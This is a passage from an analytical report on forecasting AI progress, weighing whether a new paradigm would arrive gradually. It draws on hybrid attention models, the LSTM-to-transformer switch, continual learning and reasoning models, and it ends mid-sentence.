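The most striking figure in the table, 9.3 per cent for Qwen3-Next, is the least informative about hybrids. Besides adding the new layers, Alibaba made the model activate far fewer of its parameters for each token and trained it on 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, so those two changes alone would cut it to about 4 per cent. Alibaba's achievement was keeping performance from falling, and the new layers are only one of several possible reasons it succeeded.

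NVIDIA's comparison has a similar problem. NVIDIA ran its own model and the rivals on different serving software, which may explain some of the difference in speed. Its smallest lead, 1.6 times, was over Qwen3.5, which is itself a hybrid. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) counts 15 full attention layers among the 60 in the version NVIDIA tested.

Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid are better evidence because their developers compared them with transformers trained in the same way, or nearly so. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear beat full attention on every task they tested. Merrill and colleagues found that Olmo Hybrid needed 49 per cent less compute to reach the same MMLU score and 35 per cent less to predict web text equally well. After the first stage of training, it was worse at writing code than the transformer, Olmo 3, scoring 17.1 against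 19.6, but it caught up in the next stage.

They also trained smaller models to separate the effect of the new layers from the effect of mixing. At about a billion parameters, the transformer's average error on a set of test questions was 0.682 bits per byte. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers had an error of 0.677 and the hybrid 0.669, so mixing was better than either method alone. With Mamba-2 layers, the hybrid's error of 0.698 was lower than the pure model's 0.718 but still higher than the transformer's. So a hybrid doesn't always beat the old method, and how much it gains depends on how good the new component is.

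According to Merrill and colleagues, the hybrid lowers the whole curve of error against compute without changing the exponent, which sets how quickly error falls as compute grows. In this report's terms, that is a one-off gain rather than a lasting change of slope. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, using 35 to 49 per cent less compute is equivalent to five to eight months of ordinary progress.

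In July 2026, about nine months after Kimi Linear, Moonshot announced K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 58 times as many (Kimi, 2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 uses Moonshot's new linear layers for three of every four attention layers, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that its trillion-parameter predecessor used standard attention throughout. Moonshot claims that new layers, data and training methods together made K3 about two and a half times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. That is about eleven months of progress at Epoch's rate. By the company's own account, K3 still trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new layers went from a moderate-sized test to a flagship model in under a year without causing a jump at the frontier.

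### A developer that went back

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, abandoned its hybrid. MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, mixed linear and full attention, but M2, released that October, used full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, the company's head of pre-training, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several facts. The team designed a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model.

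MiniMax also lacked suitable software. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens, but Sun wrote that many linear designs are slowed down by moving data in and out of memory. They also lose more accuracy when engineers store their numbers in a compact form. A company that serves millions of conversations saves money by reusing its work on text that many requests share, and by having a predictor that uses little compute draft several tokens for the full model to check. Engineers had developed both techniques for full attention and would have to adapt them to linear attention. Sun thought all these problems could be solved, and Moonshot has since dealt with one of them. It says K3's linear layers made it difficult to reuse earlier work in the usual way, so it wrote a new version of the technique and contributed it to vLLM, a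 widely used open-source program for running LLMs.

MiniMax tried another hybrid for M2, this time starting from trained weights. The team took a model with full attention, restricted some of its layers to a sliding window of recent tokens, and trained it on up to trillions more tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that scores on MMLU and a mathematics test barely changed. On a task of finding the most common words in a 128,000-token text, the score fell from 90 to 72. When the model had to translate into a language it could learn only from the prompt, its score fell from 44.8 to 27.2.

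Early in its original training, the model had learned how to retrieve distant information, and Sun reports that further training could hardly change how it did so. The team could have kept full attention in the parts of the network responsible for retrieval, but found it nearly impossible to identify them all. Inherited weights can therefore hinder a developer as well as help, because they contain skills that rely on the parts the developer wants to replace.

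Others have had more success with sliding windows. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that such hybrids match or beat full attention if the model can learn to give little or no attention to any token when it doesn't need to. Sun had denied that the lack of this ability caused MiniMax's trouble. *Architecture-Aware Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning* (2026) reports a more successful conversion of an already trained model, a small mathematics model that the researchers retrained on 42 billion tokens. Success in mathematics doesn't show that a converted model would do as well with long documents, where MiniMax's failed.

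MiniMax has since decided against full attention too. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* describes its next design, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) dates the first public diagram of the design to 26 May 2026. MiniMax adopted one efficient method, dropped it and took up another in less than a year and a half.

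This history supports Greenblatt on one point, because developers do experiment with partial replacements and keep those that work. But the early hybrid matched the old method on the tests everyone was using and fell behind on an ability those tests didn't measure. A forecaster who relied on those scores would have put the hybrid on the trend when it was below it. Forecasters could also underestimate a hybrid that has a new ability standard benchmarks miss.

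### Whether these hybrids involve a new paradigm

None of these models is a new paradigm in the sense used here, because they all learn by gradient descent to predict the next token in much the same data. Merrill and colleagues call hybrids an extension of the language-modelling paradigm. Researchers also designed the new layers to fit into existing models. A Gated DeltaNet layer takes the same kinds of input and produces the same form of output as the attention layer it replaces, so engineers can swap them with only small adjustments to the rest of the model.

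The evidence is therefore strongest for the easiest kind of combination. A method that learned by a different rule, or had no layers to exchange, would need a looser connection to LLMs. MiniMax's difficulties suggest that even a small change to one component can take a competent team several attempts. If a more radical method took years to combine with LLMs, it might overtake them on its own before anyone had built a good hybrid. The third premise would then fail, even though combination was possible in principle.

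### Continual learning in parts

Continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills during use, would be a bigger change because it would turn experience into ability in a different way. Developers now train a model, release it and then mostly leave its weights alone. Many people who doubt that LLMs are enough for AGI consider continual learning the main thing LLMs lack.

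The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made that case in June 2025, in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He had tried using LLMs for small tasks in his own work and found that they could not improve with feedback as a human employee would. He expected a huge discontinuity in the value of AI once someone solved this, since copies doing different jobs throughout the economy could pool what they learned. But he also expected plenty of warning, because developers have strong reasons to release anything useful quickly, so people should see a flawed early version before one that learns like a person. In December 2025 he compared the problem to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have kept improving since. He thought learning on the job at a human level might take another five to ten years.

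Value could rise suddenly after flawed early versions if the most valuable part comes last. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each learn a different useful thing every day. If each copy keeps only its own lessons, it knows 30 new things after a month. If developers find a way to merge the lessons without damage, each copy knows 30,000. Customers would pay for a model that could learn but not merge lessons, but this partial version would give little idea of what the complete version was worth.

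Some of the parts already exist. The linear layers in hybrids learn in a narrow sense, since their update rule stores new associations and corrects old ones as the model reads. But the model clears these associations before it starts the next text. In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues went further with a model that keeps training itself to predict the text it is reading, which compresses the content into some of its weights. With three billion parameters, it used longer texts as well as a transformer with full attention did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. Like linear layers, it was worse at finding exact details.

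Training a model's weights on new facts tends to damage its old knowledge. Jessy Lin and colleagues tested a remedy in October 2025. They used a model with a large added memory and updated only the entries most specific to the new facts. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning but by 11 per cent with their method, and it learned the new facts equally well. The memory is an added module of the kind described earlier, inside an otherwise familiar transformer.

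A model can also accumulate lessons outside its weights. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that the latest version, M2.7, investigates failed training runs and edits its own scaffold (the program that gives it tools and instructions) over several rounds of machine-learning work. These edits can last, and engineers can read them, but they don't change the model's weights.

These examples support Patel's expectation of early versions, because each part works without the others and builds on an existing LLM. They don't yet show how much a complete version would add. Researchers tested them mostly on recalling facts, predicting text and a limited range of technical tasks, whereas someone who learns a job over six months also acquires judgement.

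Greenblatt does not think the distinction between continual learning and other training matters much. An AI might acquire a skill through some general algorithm that keeps updating it, or other AIs might construct practice tasks and train it on those. If either process is quick and cheap, the AI ends up able to do the job. On this view, developers already do a slow and expensive form of continual learning when they collect data, retrain and release a new model every few months. Shortening that cycle to weeks and then to hours would be a gradual improvement, though each step might make AI considerably more useful.

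### Would human data help a brain-like AI?

Byrnes doubts that any of this applies to the paradigm he expects. He thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is the part that matters, and that the brain's other components are either irrelevant to LLMs or already familiar to their developers. Developers already use feedback loops, learning from prediction errors and learning from unlabelled data wherever these help. A partial copy of the brain without the cortex's algorithm would therefore add nothing new to an LLM.

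Byrnes also objects to mixing in imitation. If people in an LLM's training data respond to a situation in a certain way, the LLM will automatically tend to respond the same way. People don't learn like that. When Alice hears Bob say something odd, she may ask him what he means. Byrnes imagines installing a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation arises, and he expects it would hinder her understanding. He agrees that being able to predict Bob's words is useful, but he distinguishes this from repeating them. He would expect any mixture that includes imitation to be no better than an LLM and probably worse.

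Greenblatt replied that he was not imagining a reflex of this kind, and that LLMs often don't work that way either. Training on miscellaneous code from the internet makes them better in many other contexts, so they must learn more than which response follows which situation. He thinks people also learn a good deal by imitation, much of it unconsciously. Byrnes may prefer to call this prediction, but Greenblatt's argument depends on whether data from people would make a new system progress more gradually through the human range. People have seen far less text than an LLM, and Greenblatt guesses that a human brain would perform better if someone could modify its algorithm to learn from the best available human data on the scale of 10^26 FLOP. Even if the mature method didn't need such data, he expects developers to use the data to get earlier returns.

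The history of Go gives some support to both. The first AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games and became much stronger. The mature method didn't need imitation, as Byrnes would expect, but the version that used imitation came first, so people had more than a year's notice. Greenblatt also suspects, from circumstantial evidence, that the first AlphaGo needed a larger increase in compute to progress from weak to strong human play.

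Byrnes has suggested Go as an imperfect analogy, in which LLMs correspond to earlier Go programs and the new paradigm corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that the analogy implies a different future from the one Byrnes expects. Earlier Go programs already played quite well, so LLMs would automate a substantial part of human work first. The new paradigm would then need a year or two and an enormous amount of compute to surpass the best people, whereas Byrnes expects a small team to achieve this with little time or compute.

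Greenblatt has the stronger argument about human data, because Byrnes grants that learning to predict people is useful and that a brain-like system could train on text to do it. But this does not settle how the trend would behave. A mixture affects the best available score only if it can do something that LLMs alone cannot, and Byrnes claims that this happens only when the research is almost finished. If he is right, the additions in the example are zero in every year instead of 3, 8 and 15 points, and the steep newcomer's rise in year four is the full 100. Researchers could produce evidence against him by adding part of a brain-like learning algorithm to an LLM and showing, while that algorithm is still far from complete, that the result beats an otherwise identical model.

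## The transformer as a test

Researchers were already recording language models' scores when the field switched from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to transformers, so we can check how the switch affected the trend. A team at Google presented the transformer in 2017, and within a couple of years it had replaced the LSTM as the standard design for language models. Both learn by gradient descent, so the change was smaller than the one Byrnes expects. But it was much larger than replacing some of a transformer's layers, and nearly all of today's LLMs are based on the transformer.

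### From a running summary to attention

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, sub-networks called gates set how much of the old summary to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. If a pronoun refers to somebody mentioned 300 tokens earlier, the information about that person has to survive 300 updates of the summary. Training is also slow, because the network can't process the 300th token until it has finished the first 299, and modern chips get most of their speed from doing many calculations at once.

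Instead of keeping a running summary, a transformer uses attention layers that compare each token with every earlier one. Each layer then averages the information attached to those earlier tokens, giving more weight to better matches, so information about a name can pass directly to a later pronoun that refers to it. In training, the whole text is available from the start, and the chip can process all its tokens at the same time.

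Most of the transformer's parts existed before 2017. In 2014, researchers added attention to recurrent translation networks, so that the network could draw on particular words of the original sentence while producing the translation. Researchers then developed self-attention, which relates the tokens of a single text to one another. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train, were also already in use. The transformer's designers removed the recurrent part and ran several attention operations in parallel in each layer.

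Thane Ruthenis offered transformers as a clear example of discontinuity, but he compared them with fully connected networks, a much older design in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Others replied that this comparison leaves out the history in between, and that at most the step from LSTM to transformer could count as a single discontinuity. The order of events fits Greenblatt's premises well. Attention was first useful in a hybrid with a recurrent network, and researchers knew about it for three years before anyone showed that a network could work without recurrence.

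Machine translation had just gone through a more abrupt change. From 2014, neural networks quickly overtook complicated hand-designed systems that worked on entirely different principles.

### Whether the error rate jumped

The usual measure of a language model's error is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

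One person who argued with Ruthenis saw essentially no jump in a graph of perplexity over time when transformers arrived. The slope may have changed, by less than a factor of two, but even that could come from a switch between two ways of measuring the error. On this reading, the transformer mainly let developers make better use of compute, which they had begun to increase exponentially shortly before, and its success then led them to invest more.

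Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied the trend more systematically. They used test results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which the same resources count for more in later years:

loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective training data)^β

The effective quantities equal the real ones multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate. Fitting this formula produced Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Because the formula assumes steady progress, it would spread even a large jump over the whole period. But Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's effect separately, and found that it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, with a range from 3 to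 46. That equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at their average rate.

The best available score also improves because developers use more compute. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year while algorithms became about 2.8 times as efficient, so effective compute grew nearly twelvefold a year. At that rate, a sevenfold gain equals about ten months of progress, which could easily go unnoticed in noisy test results. This probably understates the jump somewhat, since the average rate includes years in which the transformer was driving progress. Even the top of the range, a factor of 46, would equal only about four years of algorithmic progress, similar to the jump from AlexNet.

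### Accounting for a factor of 22,000

An eight-month halving time compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible and measured each by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a given loss and a new one needs 20, the gain is fivefold.

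They began with ablations, experiments that change one component at a time. The test model was a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Component | Better and worse version | Gain when tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Function applied inside each unit | SwiGLU, GeLU | 1.17 |
| Way of encoding word order | Rotary, sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Rescaling of numbers (RMSNorm) | Before each layer, after it | 1.87 |
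| Schedule for the size of training steps | Three common schedules | under 1.05 |
| Rule for adjusting the weights | AdamW, SGD | 1.67 |

The improvements produced a smaller gain together than expected from their separate effects. Multiplying those effects gives a predicted efficiency gain of 21.7 times from an LSTM to a modern transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Undoing four improvements made since 2017 together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from separate tests. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing improvements separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The mismatch could make the car worse than the original Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much the engine had improved.

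Some innovations were difficult to test on such a small model, so the estimates for them come from the literature. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, might give a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) a factor of about 1.6. Multiplied by the 7.9 from the experiments, these come to about 76, which leaves a gap of about 290-fold.

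The researchers then tested whether the gains were scale-dependent, meaning that they grew with scale. They trained LSTMs and two kinds of transformer, a modern one and a "retro" one without the four later improvements, at many sizes up to 29 million parameters. The modern and retro transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate. The LSTMs improved more slowly, so the transformer's advantage over them grew with scale.

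The other scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The mistake did little harm in small models. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, correcting it gives a gain of about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4x at 10^22 and 18x at 10^24.

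They extended all these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Correction of the scaling rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a log scale because the factors multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

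### The same change at low and high compute

The fitted curves make it possible to follow the effect of the architecture alone. A loss of about 1.9 is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted it and fitted the rest, the excess loss, as a power of compute C:

- LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Retro transformer: excess loss = 74.9 × C^−0.089

A retro transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP has an excess loss of 74.9 × (10^16)^−0.089, or about 2.8. An LSTM trained with C FLOP has an excess loss of 39.7 × C^−0.067, so it needs about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to do equally well. The transformer is therefore about 14 times as efficient. The table repeats the calculation for larger models.

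| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Excess loss | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.8 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 times |
| 10^18 | 1.9 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62 times |
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 times |
| 10^22 | 0.8 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 times |

The constants are rounded, but the results are close to the paper's, which are an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and about 1,300 times (352 × 3.7) at 2023 levels.

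Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the advantage, even though neither design changes. A laboratory that had tested the transformer only at 10^16 FLOP would have underestimated its eventual value almost a hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even perform worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so a developer could reject them after a cheap test. Experts might therefore examine a weak early version of a new paradigm without anyone learning how strong it will become. Testing at two or three scales helps because it shows the advantage growing, but a fair comparison at each scale costs money and requires careful tuning.

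Nobody could get the transformer's whole gain in 2017. Going from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP requires a million times as much compute, which takes nearly ten years if compute grows 4.1-fold a year. So the gain arrived gradually, as developers bought more chips. In the record of the best scores, this one invention could look like a steady series of inventions.

Whether this counts as algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, identical in design but trained with increasing compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so progress against that baseline is zero. A forecaster who extends the 63 per cent trend is therefore predicting more compute for an existing design rather than a flow of new ideas.

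### How firm the numbers are

Anson Ho, the first author of the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, finds scale dependence a plausible explanation of his result. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he points out that the first version of the paper extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17. Only the first row of the table above is anywhere near the range of the experiments.

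Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimate over such distances. If the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents is up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might have helped the LSTM, since few people have studied how to scale one. Each change's share of the gain is more stable. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarised the first version, attributed 91 per cent of the gain at 2025 compute levels to the two scale-dependent changes.

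Better data are a rival explanation for rapid progress, particularly on practical tests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and text datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the 2019 data did, while the newest recipe improved efficiency by a factor of only 3.7. All the recipes used transformers, so the result doesn't measure the effect of switching from LSTMs, but it supports the finding that later design changes contributed modestly at small scale.

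Patel and Han argue that this later work on models was still important, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Very large training runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and many innovations prevent these problems without reducing the calculations needed in a small run. Similarly, the transformer's ability to process tokens in parallel lets developers keep thousands of chips busy, a benefit that an efficiency measure based only on the number of calculations leaves out.

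### Byrnes's reading: one big idea and a few refinements

If most of the progress came from the transformer and more compute, researchers have found rather little since. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have made training perhaps ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He counts other kinds of progress separately: methods for handling longer texts, engineering for particular chips, better data, and changes such as learning from human feedback that are hard to express as efficiency.

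He checked this against nanochat, a small open-source model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy put the cost of training it at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 2019 model that performed about equally well. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests the fall could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The division is a guess, but it shows that a large fall in cost doesn't require an equally large improvement in the algorithm.

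The question matters to Byrnes because of what might happen after LLMs. He leans towards the view that people trying to do something in machine learning quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with their hardware and data. Others expect a huge stock of improvements that together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but take thousands of person-years to find. If Byrnes is right, a new paradigm would not spend years in the wasteful early form that Greenblatt expects, because researchers would soon remove most of the waste.

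Byrnes does not consider the history of LLMs strong evidence, and notes that he has never trained one. A commenter objected that recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 contain dozens of innovations that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. One of these, an optimiser called Muon, may be worth a factor of two by itself. A co-author of the paper replied that it covers only the period up to 2023. Byrnes originally put the later improvements at a factor of three to five, but raised this to ten after such comments.

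The transformer's history can also support Greenblatt if LSTMs and transformers count as one paradigm of neural language models. That paradigm existed for years in a form that would have needed about a thousand times as much compute to match the models of 2023, and people could use and improve LSTMs throughout that time. If the paradigm instead began with the transformer in 2017, its first version was already within a factor of about ten of today's core algorithm, as Byrnes would expect.

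Byrnes expects the next paradigm to arrive more abruptly than LLMs did, for two reasons. Its abilities would not depend on training data, so it could not improve gradually as people collected better data. It would also need very little compute to reach AGI, so researchers could test new ideas quickly. If so, the slow growth of computing clusters, which spread the transformer's gains over years, would not slow its progress.

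### What follows if most gains depend on scale

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how fast algorithms would have improved from 2017 to 2025 without more compute, using figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. With the actual growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency rises 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. With compute frozen at 10^18 FLOP, it rises 155-fold, doubling about every thirteen months, and almost all of that gain comes from the switch from LSTM to transformer.

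Scale may matter even more than the paper found. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites other estimates of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a twentyfold gain at 10^20. These estimates disagree, but in both the gain grows with compute.

Forethought groups algorithms into separate pools, each of which becomes useful once developers have enough compute. It argues that past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests that progress would also be slower if AIs did the research while compute stayed fixed. But a pool that becomes useful at 10^32 FLOP may contain far more than the earlier ones did, so the past may be a poor guide. A limit on the size of training runs would stay effective longer than earlier estimates implied. Slowing algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing would be harder,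 because more compute makes good ideas easier to notice. Someone who tried even a badly built transformer in 2026 might find it a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM instead of a thousand times, which would still be easy to notice.

A scale-dependent method also brings a larger gain if people discover it late. Suppose researchers had kept scaling up LSTMs and first tried the transformer in 2023. By the estimates above, the first full-sized model would have been about 1,300 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with about 77 times in 2017. If the only other progress had come from compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the switch would have equaled about five years of progress instead of three. A large compute overhang would therefore make such a method's arrival more abrupt. But abundant compute also makes the method less likely to stay undiscovered for so long, provided that someone tries it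 at a scale where its advantage shows.

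## Reasoning models as a test

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first "reasoning model". OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. By then people were testing every important model on many benchmarks and extrapolating from the results, so we can check how wrong a forecast made just before o1-preview would have been.

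Reasoning models are a smaller change than the switch from LSTMs to transformers was. They are still transformers and still learn by gradient descent. But they changed how compute turns into ability, since developers could now raise scores by training models on problems with checkable answers and by letting them think for longer. They therefore meet only half of this report's definition of a new paradigm.

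### From a prompting trick to a training method

An LLM does about the same amount of calculation for each token it produces, so it can do little calculation on a hard problem if it must answer with a single number. In 2022 researchers at Google got around this by changing only the prompt. They put a few worked examples before the question, and the model wrote out its own intermediate steps, using each one in the next. This chain-of-thought prompting raised their largest model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from about 18 per cent to about 57 per cent. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters gained little or nothing, so the benefit depended on scale, as the transformer's did.

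The same year, a group from Stanford and Google turned the trick into a training method called STaR, short for "self-taught reasoner". They had a model write out its reasoning for many questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. This let the model improve at reasoning with very few human-written solutions. The training was still ordinary next-token prediction, on text the model had written itself.

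STaR selects reasoning only by its final answer, so it can reinforce bad steps that happen to lead to a correct one. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had people mark each step of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, and trained a model to predict the marks. An LLM then wrote many solutions to each problem, and this model picked one. It picked correct solutions more often than a model trained only on final answers. The LLM that wrote the solutions was a familiar one, and the improvement came from using more compute on each question.

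o1-preview combined long chains of thought with reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI probably started from its existing model GPT-4o, and the reasoning training most likely added less than 20 per cent to the training compute. The new model thus kept GPT-4o's design and most of what it had learned. In competitive programming it reached the 62nd percentile of human contestants, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, as *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* reports.

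OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024 and o3 the following April. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. It built R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary LLM released less than a month earlier, using about 18 per cent as much compute as V3's original training. V3 had already learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1. Later models learned to use tools such as search engines while they reasoned.

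Greenblatt's first three premises fit this history well. Weak versions of reasoning models existed for more than two years, large developers worked on them, and each version ran on an existing LLM. Developers also commonly used chain-of-thought prompting when they tested ordinary models, so the trend before o1-preview already included some of the benefit of reasoning.

### What reasoning was worth in compute

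Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute (compute for the first stage of training, on text) GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successors. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of earlier GPT models, then used the curve to find the compute that corresponded to o1's score. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on GPQA diamond, a set of advanced science questions. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of about 10.

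Effective compute for language models grew nearly twelvefold a year, as described in the previous section, so a tenfold gain equals about eleven months of progress. Only about half of the gain for Claude came from training. The rest came from thinking longer, which made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and users pay for those extra tokens every time they ask a question.

The gain also varied a lot between tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped greatly with competition mathematics but hardly at all with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch suspects that developers find it easier to train on tasks whose answers they can check, but says it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on any particular benchmark.

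### Epoch's search for an acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks

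Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can have both a jump and a kink |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that join at a date the data select | Can have a kink |
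| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Unlimited growth by a fixed date |

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch used an expanding-window test. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later scores. It then added one model at a time through the rest of the data, refitting the curves and making new predictions each time. Epoch mainly measured the typical error over the following six months, but it also checked the error for the next model alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

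Epoch repeated the analysis with four versions of the data, because a burst of releases can look like faster progress. One version used only models that set a record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values. Epoch also removed individual models or blocks of days to see whether a different curve would fit best. Its broad conclusions held in all of these checks.

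Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study's evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than its evidence that this happened in a single step.

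Forecasters could not have used the winning curve in August 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit a line to. Epoch also knew when it chose the candidates that separating reasoning models from the rest was the division to try. The test shows that this division predicted later progress well once the first reasoning models were out.

WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single line fit them best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

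Epoch warns that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and have tried hardest to improve their models. It also can't tell which change caused the acceleration, because over the same few months developers began using more compute for each answer, relying more on reinforcement learning and having models write out their reasoning.

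### The jump in years of earlier progress

The ECI table that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026 allows a direct calculation. The scale has no natural unit, and Epoch sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held the record when o1-preview came out, followed in June 2024. The best score had therefore risen by 3.0 points a year. Twelve weeks later o1-preview scored 135.8, which is 5.1 points above the extended line. By the formula from AI Impacts, the jump is

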